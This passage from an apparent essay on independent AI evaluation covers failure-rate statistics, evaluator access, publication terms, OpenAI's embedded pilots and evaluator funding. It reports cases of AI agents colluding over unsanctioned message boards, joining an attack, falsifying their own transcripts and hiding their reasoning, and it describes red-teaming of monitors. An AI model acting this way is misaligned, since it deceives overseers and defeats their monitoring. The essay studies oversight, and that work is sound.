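Attackers cause a different problem because they do not choose questions at random. A fraudster who finds one wording that makes the chatbot reveal a balance will use it again, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use can happen thousands of times. The bank can learn almost nothing about this risk from an average rate over typical customers. It needs people to attack the chatbot, and it has to count their attempts correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt to break the system, which Kaur argues should count as one trial. For the same reason, PRISM Eval's 27,000 adaptive prompts to the Changi Airport chatbot were not 27,000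 independent trials.

One failed attack can be informative. Kaur gives an example, with invented numbers, in which an attack method succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the tested system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting as much evidence from a fixed set of ordinary test prompts might require more than 4,000 clean results. But if the method also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The evaluator can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by trying the method on a chatbot with a known weakness. Measuring the success rate against acceptable systems is harder, because someone must first decide which systems are acceptable.

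Finally, the interval does not account for later changes to the model, the instructions or the fee tables. In March 2026, NIST described a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use, as well as testing them before release. Monitoring also partly solves the sample-size problem. A chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day produces 3,000 real customer conversations in three days, but these are evidence about the failure rate only if someone checks them.

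### Finding failures or estimating their rate

An evaluator could reply that most of this misses the purpose of a pilot. The bank wants to find and fix problems, and one confirmed case helps with that at any sample size. If the chatbot reveals another customer's balance in the fourth conversation, the engineers know without a confidence interval that this can happen, and they can work on a fix.

This is right about whether a failure is possible, but one failure may reveal little about the rate. Kaur's method compares how well two possible rates explain a result. A pilot of 300 conversations with no failures is about 4.5 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is fairly good evidence for the lower rate. A pilot with exactly one failure is still about 2.3 times as likely at the lower rate, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would produce three failures on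 average. For rarer failures, one failure is more informative than a clean pilot. A clean pilot hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.05%, but a single failure is about 1.7 times as likely at the higher rate. At any of these rates, a failure that the evaluator can reproduce proves that the chatbot is capable of it, and no number of clean conversations could disprove that.

Before the launch of a bank's chatbot, while engineers can still change it, finding failures is more useful than estimating how often they occur. The same is true for failures so serious that one is enough to delay the launch. In both cases, the evaluator should choose the conversations most likely to cause trouble and follow up anything odd. Estimating a failure rate is more useful when the bank has to decide whether it can tolerate an occasional wrong fee, how many staff it needs to correct mistakes, or what to tell an insurer.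 For that, the evaluator should sample conversations in the same proportions as customers will have them, including the dull ones.

Hostile and ordinary conversations should not be combined into one percentage. If the evaluator finds five failures in 100 deliberately hostile conversations, the 5% rate applies to those attacks, and the rate among ordinary customers could be far lower. A pilot can include both kinds, but its estimate for ordinary customers will be less precise. If 100 of 300 conversations are hostile, the other 200 can support an upper bound no lower than 1.5% on the ordinary failure rate, even if none of them contains a failure.

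## What outside evaluators may see and publish at an AI developer

An evaluator can reliably bound a model's failure rate without knowing how the developer trained the model, what other versions exist, or whether the developer's staff follow the company's safety rules. To find out, the evaluator needs access to material that developers keep secret. Developers grant this access by contract, and the same contract usually limits what the evaluator may publish.

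### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can test a model through its public interface. This can prove that the model can do a task or that a particular failure occurs, but the evaluator has to trust the developer about which version is answering. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer may have a reason to swap versions between a test and a release, because the version that sells best may not do best in an audit. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that evaluators can check which version they tested without learning anything about its design.

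An evaluator can better estimate the most that a model can do by testing a version without safeguards. Comparing that version with the ordinary one also shows how much the safeguards prevent. Some evaluators get further technical data. They need fewer repeated runs to estimate the model's average performance if they can see the probability it gives to each possible next word, and access to its internal activity lets them search more efficiently for inputs that make it misbehave.

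Reasoning traces can contain signs of why a model acted as it did, but they are good evidence only if training has not taught the model to hide those signs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) warns that mistakes in training setup can reward a model for how its reasoning looks, which gives it an incentive to be less open. Someone who reads only the finished model's reasoning can't tell whether this happened.

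Checkpoints, the versions saved during training, can help with that. A model may start to scheme partway through training and later stop writing such thoughts down, or learn to phrase them innocently. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements showing that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Apollo Research also tested o3 checkpoints from a training run without safety training. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time. Testing only the late checkpoint would not have shown that the rate rose during training.

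Apollo has proposed three levels of access to training. At the first level, evaluators test checkpoints, which shows how a model behaves on the evaluators' own tasks. At the second, they examine the training data and rollouts, the records of the model's attempts at training tasks. These can show whether the model misbehaved during training itself and whether it was rewarded for it. At the third and deepest level, they review the developer's decisions, including every mid-run change to the data and every response to a warning sign. Each correction may be reasonable alone, but Apollo worries that a developer who repeatedly trains on nicer-looking reasoning could end up with a model that merely conceals its aims.

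Internal records let evaluators check whether a developer's safety claims follow from its own evidence. For example, they may show that a reassuring result came from a test that used only weak attacks. Interviews reveal unwritten practices and let evaluators compare the official account with what staff experience, though people may censor themselves in front of an outsider. Evaluators can also use the developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR said some of its findings would have been far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

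| Access | Conclusion it can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model can do a task, or a particular failure occurs | Which version answered, and whether a failed task was beyond the model |
| Version without safeguards | A better estimate of maximum capability and of what the safeguards prevent | How the model behaves in use inside the company |
| Reasoning traces | Signs of why the model acted, including sandbagging | Whether training taught the model to hide such signs |
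| Training checkpoints | A tendency grew or disappeared during training | Whether it appeared in the developer's real training tasks |
| Training data and rollouts | Training did or did not reward the behaviour | How staff responded |
| Internal records | The developer's claims do or do not follow from its evidence | Anything nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | How people apply the rules in practice | Anything staff are unwilling to say |

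The investigation of the hacking incident at Hugging Face shows how closely conclusions depend on access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board through which the AI agents had communicated. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The scope agreed with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but only OpenAI reported on the role of training. It wrote that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model.

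According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may also occur while a model is in use only inside the company, before the usual tests for a public release. The argument is convincing within its scope, but Apollo wants to do such work itself and would benefit from demand for it. More access is also of limited use without people to make use of it. At OpenAI, the investigators had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

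### Written approval before publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers keep the right to use their results for research, teaching and academic publication, as long as the use is noncommercial and they disclose no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. They must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it.

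The definition of confidential information makes these terms stricter. It covers the tester's own work for OpenAI, including anything produced with a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. A tester that found something alarming in such a model could not warn the public without OpenAI's permission. The definition also covers the contract's terms, so a tester would need permission to tell readers exactly what restrictions it had accepted.

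In another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not apply to results from publicly available versions that appear in non-commercial research publications. The excerpts use different names for the parties and appear to come from more than one contract, so these looser terms may not have applied to every tester.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after this review, so it has approved some. The list can't show how often OpenAI refused approval or asked for changes, because a refused report would not be public. The published clause sets no deadline for a decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal. Even if OpenAI never abused this power, an evaluator that needed its approval would have had a reason to leave out a sentence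 OpenAI might dislike.

These terms persisted after 2025. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final model, a version without its safeguards, the raw chain of thought and updated answers about some of OpenAI's internal practices. METR disclosed at the top of its report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Confidentiality and accuracy alone do not easily explain why a communications team was involved.

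By September, OpenAI was proposing less restrictive terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles under which developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. The right to request redactions gives a developer less control than the right to approve the whole report, though how much less depends on what happens when the evaluator refuses a request.

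With the principles, OpenAI also began asking outsiders to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Evaluators would check the evidence and whether staff had met the conditions the argument depended on. They cannot do this through a public interface.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

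OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, introduced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal material. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have subverted control during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds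 Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's outlines of its planned work with METR and Goodfire.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would safeguards detect it? | How well do OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and did existing checks miss any? | What can a model's internals show about problems in training? |
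| Duration and staff | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | In phases, the first covering one training run | Interpretability researchers, with no end date in OpenAI's outline |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Model internals |
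| Payment | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR's policy is to take no money from AI companies | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it |
| Publication and redaction | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | One report; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | In METR's August investigation, OpenAI could redact non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |
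| Disputes | OpenAI's general protocol for the pilots | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general protocol for the pilots | OpenAI's general protocol for the pilots |

The projects differ in kind as well as in length. Apollo will test specific claims and publish a conclusion on them. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected, which is useful for finding unexpected problems but not for learning much about other runs. The two have also provisionally agreed to a second project on OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and Goodfire's results are probably best read as those of a specialist supplier.

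Transluce has published the most complete terms. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may see the report before release and request redactions. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one such model.

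That second limit keeps some of the most useful information from the public, since one reason to embed evaluators is to examine models before the public can use them. Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a dispute directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not resolve it. The committee has authority over OpenAI, but the public will have to trust it to act on the findings.

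Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a sensible basis, since an employee may be wrong or may be guessing about another team's work, but it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented claims. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, though presumably without repeating the statement.

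### The dispute over "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's announcement of the pilots did not mention this promise and instead linked the pilots to commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but says the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise.

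In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the evaluators' access as very narrow and said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If someone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work.

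OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Developers have good reasons to start small. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders working on site may accidentally see trade secrets, that message channels mix safety matters with personal and unrelated material, and that supervising visitors takes up security staff's time. A first pilot can show which restrictions are necessary. But the pilots do not fulfil the September promise. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

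Part of the disagreement is about which employees' level of access an evaluator should have, since hardly anyone at a large company can open every system. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the people who assess risks internally or as senior alignment researchers, and requiring the developer to give a specific reason whenever it denies a request. Those researchers do not normally need permission to speak to a colleague, so the critics are right that the November terms fall short, at least on staff contact.

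In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo did not think it had enough access to do the job credibly. According to its head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI took the work to concern only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

The article deserves limited weight. Its opening says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, but it does not describe any access that OpenAI granted and later withdrew. When Apollo announced the pilot in November, it said the pilot had "scoped rules of access", and EconoTimes reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards. The safest reading is that the terms were narrow from the start and that Apollo accepted them with reservations. If Apollo reports in 2027 that it found no subversion, readers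 will need to check how much of OpenAI's training that conclusion covers.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was unilaterally committing to host an embedded review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

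Continuous access spares evaluators from relearning the company's systems at each visit of six weeks or four months. It also lets them start investigating an incident immediately and check whether a fix still works after the next change. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for these reasons, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also warn that evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's point of view. One remedy is to have colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings.

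METR's November 2026 assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research is the best available test of how the pledge works in practice. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some called for new regulation. METR was evidently able to publish a report that wasn't reassuring, but Anthropic's redactions still prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind it.

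OpenAI's pilots had not produced comparable reports by early December, so the two companies' results cannot yet be compared directly. On the published terms, Anthropic promised broader and more lasting access, while Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a clearer route for unresolved disputes. METR's March pilot at Anthropic apparently had no formal procedure for escalating a serious finding that the company declined to act on. Anthropic acted quickly on some findings, but doing so was its own decision.

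### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff contact was already sensitive at OpenAI before the pilots began. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

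The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public record does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately punish an employee for giving secrets to an outsider, even one the employee is supposed to work with, but it could also use such a rule to punish candour. Employees who hear about the case may not know which happened, and may say less to the next evaluator. That would weaken the evidence from interviews even if OpenAI's account is correct.

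An approved list offers some protection because staff on it know that OpenAI permits them to talk. But the company also chooses who is on the list, and the most worried staff may not be. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November pilots unacceptable. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve legal rights to report wrongdoing and protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Staff would also benefit from a written statement of what they may tell evaluators without asking first.

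### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have started to draw up the kind of standards that OpenAI says are missing. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's pilots. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

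*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in each of AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest.

The employment rule is meant to catch evaluators who work for the company they assess, but Bak-Coleman says it misses people who recently left the company, consulted for it in the past, or have a pending job offer from it. The ownership rule requires an evaluator to disclose if a competitor of the assessed company owns part of the evaluator, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman also considers the standard too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

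The hardest gap to close is the evaluator's interest in future access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. To illustrate the combined effect of the gaps, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator whose sister runs the developer and whose father invests in the developer and funds the evaluator through a charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a lucrative job.

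The example is deliberately extreme and shows what the rules might permit, not what evaluators do. Still, several of the gaps look easy to fix. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors already use cooling-off periods before someone may join a company they have inspected, or rotate staff between inspections. OpenAI's protocol for the pilots also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues warn against excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer, because few people have the necessary skills. They would rely mainly on disclosing conflicts and managing them carefully. This is reasonable for a job someone left years ago, but seems too weak for a job offer made during an assessment.

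In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for embedded work in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum asks that evaluators be meaningfully independent, have full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts. A frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. Transluce does not have quite full editorial control at OpenAI, given the ban on results about internal-only models. Goodfire and Apollo also sell products, so a reader would want to know whether OpenAI is a customer of either.

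The letter also asks companies to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and to let them report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. OpenAI's choice of four organisations fits the first request well. But the pilots mostly cover different questions, so they may give few chances to see whether two evaluators would reach the same answer.

The remaining condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation, with active help from the company. Transluce's announcement shows what this can look like before any results exist. An evaluator with poor access can still meet this condition, as long as it discloses that the access was poor.

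### The right to report one's own limits

Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions of its work, the questions it could not assess, and how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its conclusions. Transluce will report on access in more detail, listing what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

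Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no sign of deception in a training run. The finding is fairly reassuring if the evaluator chose its own sample from the whole run, but much less so if the developer chose the transcripts and declined a request for more. Readers could not tell which had happened unless the report described the evaluator's access. The bank's auditor, or anyone else relying on the report, could learn more from the list of declined requests than from the conclusion.

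The right also makes redactions less damaging. A reader who knows that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a claim can treat that claim as resting on the evaluator's word. METR's Frontier Risk Report was weaker in this respect. The four companies could not veto it, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell which passages the missing context would have strengthened or qualified.

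Reporting limits does not remove them, so an evaluator that says it could not examine most of a training run still knows nothing about that part of the run. Companies may also come to treat evaluators' honest disclosure as a substitute for access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models.

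The right to disclose matters most when the company cannot block the report entirely. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer stop publication of the findings but require it to make the purpose and dates of the assessment public. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part. But it would also let the company suppress the most important reports, and readers could mistake a bare statement that an assessment took place for a good result.

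### Keeping the test private from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep some information from the developer, especially the test questions, which could contaminate the training of its next model. Even without the questions, a developer that knows how an evaluator measures success could build a model to score well on that measure.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let I_M be everything that the model's owner knows, and let P_M be the part of it that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator. Let R_E be the part of I_M that the evaluator needs for the test. There is a privacy problem if

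P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

which means that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep secret, such as the training data. The evaluator likewise has private information P_E, and the owner may require some information R_M from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either.

In an ordinary test, the developer runs the model on its own servers and receives every question in readable form. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers almost never hand over the weights of a proprietary model. Evaluators embedded at a developer may expose even more of their work. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, and Charnock and colleagues list activity logging among the usual security measures. These logs protect the developer's secrets, but they could also reveal which tests an evaluator ran and what it was looking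 for. The contract should state who may read the logs and whether the developer may train on anything in them.

In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a private safety benchmark. It was the first trial on a proprietary language model of a technical solution that, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI.

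The test ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. The hardware then produced a signed record, called an attestation, to show that the enclave was running only that code. The encrypted questions and weights entered the enclave only after this step. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

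The code was the difficult part because each side's programs contained trade secrets that the other was not supposed to read. The designers let the parties hide sections of code, but hidden sections could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. An evaluator could then approve hidden code without reading it, knowing that the code could not leak the questions.

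The pilot did not fully achieve this. Nobody could inspect or restrict some of Google's proprietary code in this way, and AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The designers estimated that the method added less than 5% to the computing required, and found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score for the model, so the trial is evidence about the method and not about Gemini.

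Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test in the same way with its own questions. Governments may have the most use for the technique, since their tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can contain classified material. The technique suits a fixed set of questions for a finished model. It would help Apollo's team at OpenAI much less, because they have to ask people for documents and explanations, and the company will learn from those requests what they suspect.

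## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

A developer that decides what an evaluator may see usually also chooses the evaluator, and often offers to pay for the work. The bank is in the same position when it hires a firm to test its chatbot. This arrangement can distort a result even if everyone is honest.

### How bias enters without anyone lying

Falsifying results, such as reporting three failures after seeing nine, is fraud, and someone who repeats the test or reads the transcripts can expose it. Payment more often affects choices that an honest evaluator could defend, and this effect is harder to detect.

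One of these effects comes from selection. Suppose ten evaluators could test the bank's chatbot, which fails in 3% of conversations. They write different questions and define failure differently, so their honest estimates vary, following a normal distribution with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the bank picked an evaluator at random, it could expect a result of 3%. If it knew their habits and always hired the most lenient, the result would average about 1.5%, because the lowest of ten such estimates is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

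The hope of further work has a similar effect. An evaluator that charges $100,000 for a test and expects five more from the same client could lose $500,000 by annoying it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small, so one company's regular contracts can make up a large part of their income. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives pushed findings toward what management preferred.

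A client can also limit what the evaluator tests. If the bank asks only whether its chatbot is polite, an evaluator can truthfully report that it is, even if the chatbot quotes the wrong fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has selected.

Finally, the evaluator may sell the client something else. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both sums at risk. An AI evaluator that also sells monitoring software or training data to its clients has the same kind of conflict of interest.

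### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the tested company pays comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

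The researchers randomly chose about half of the experiment's 473 factories for a new auditing system. Under this system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technicians revisited some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

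Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates from their smokestacks. Re-checks found that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement errors would not produce. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better people.

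The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the factories that had polluted most made the largest cuts. This matters because more truthful reports would have been of little use if nobody had changed anything in response.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because most of them took effect at the same time. Random assignment may have mattered most, or the auditors may have feared the re-checks. Copying only the central fund may not produce the whole effect.

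### What carries over to AI

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has the power the factories had, and the evaluator has the same reason to please it. Re-checking is probably easier for AI, because a developer can keep the exact version of a model, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. A second evaluator can then put the same questions to the model or score the same transcripts again. Brundage and colleagues similarly ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public checks on the quality of audits.

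Other parts of the experiment apply less well to AI. The regulator in Gujarat could compare each pollutant reading with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for how deceptive a model may be. The factories had to submit to an audit, and the regulator could punish them, whereas most AI developers accept outside tests voluntarily and could refuse an evaluator they had not chosen. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job. Few organisations can investigate a large training run, and assigning evaluators at random could send a biosecurity group to study scheming.

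The kind of dishonesty may differ as well. In Gujarat, auditors falsified readings on a large scale. The AI cases below concern money, scope, ownership and undisclosed ties, most of which a re-check of the scores would not reveal. None involves an accusation of invented results. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that client payment can corrupt testing, but it shows little about how much payment has affected AI evaluations so far.

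### OpenAI's offer and the evaluators' policies

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. This policy rules out the crudest incentive, a bonus for a good result, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

Evaluators have responded to such offers in different ways. METR lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule used to be looser. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR's head, Beth Barnes, wrote that it would accept money from individual employees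 of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if the money made up less than half of METR's funding. She also acknowledged there that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in more established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. An open fee for a defined piece of work is easier to understand than a complicated set of gifts. But about two months after publishing these norms, Apollo announced its change into a for-profit company with investors, and it now also has products to sell.

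Besides disclosing any paid evaluations, Transluce publishes how much of its revenue is connected to AI developers. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Few evaluators give figures this precise. These are uncomfortable because more than a third of Transluce's income came from people employed by two of the companies it might evaluate, and such employees often own shares in their company. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and employees of Anthropic, a competitor, gave it about five times as much as OpenAI employees did.

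Under Transluce's policy, no funder may control what Transluce publishes or put a subject off limits. Staff may not evaluate a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in that developer. The policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. A person who left Anthropic last month and still held its shares would therefore not be included in the 32%. METR's published rule also refers only to employees. Former employees can be among the richest potential donors in the field, so it would help if both organisations said how they treat donations from them.

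### An investigation that ran on $400,000 of free credits

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer for computing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the hacking incident at Hugging Face. It states that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits for running OpenAI's models. METR needed the credits, which its standard policy allows, to run the AI agents that helped it read the transcripts.

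The credits probably influenced the choice of tools, since OpenAI's credits buy time on OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A model might miss or understate faults in a closely related model, though nobody has shown that this happened here. An evaluator with its own computing budget could have repeated part of the analysis with a competitor's model, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

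OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, limiting it to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, noted that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. A short investigation needs limits, but these excluded several of the questions whose answers could have been most damaging to OpenAI.

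METR acknowledged in a footnote that its relationship with OpenAI affected its judgement calls while it was drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. It took no fee, but its footnote is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that the hope of future access affects what an evaluator writes.

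The report was still damaging to OpenAI. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An evaluator that only wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have published these findings. The influence METR described seems to have affected emphasis and wording, and outsiders can't measure how much.

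### FrontierMath: paying for the test itself

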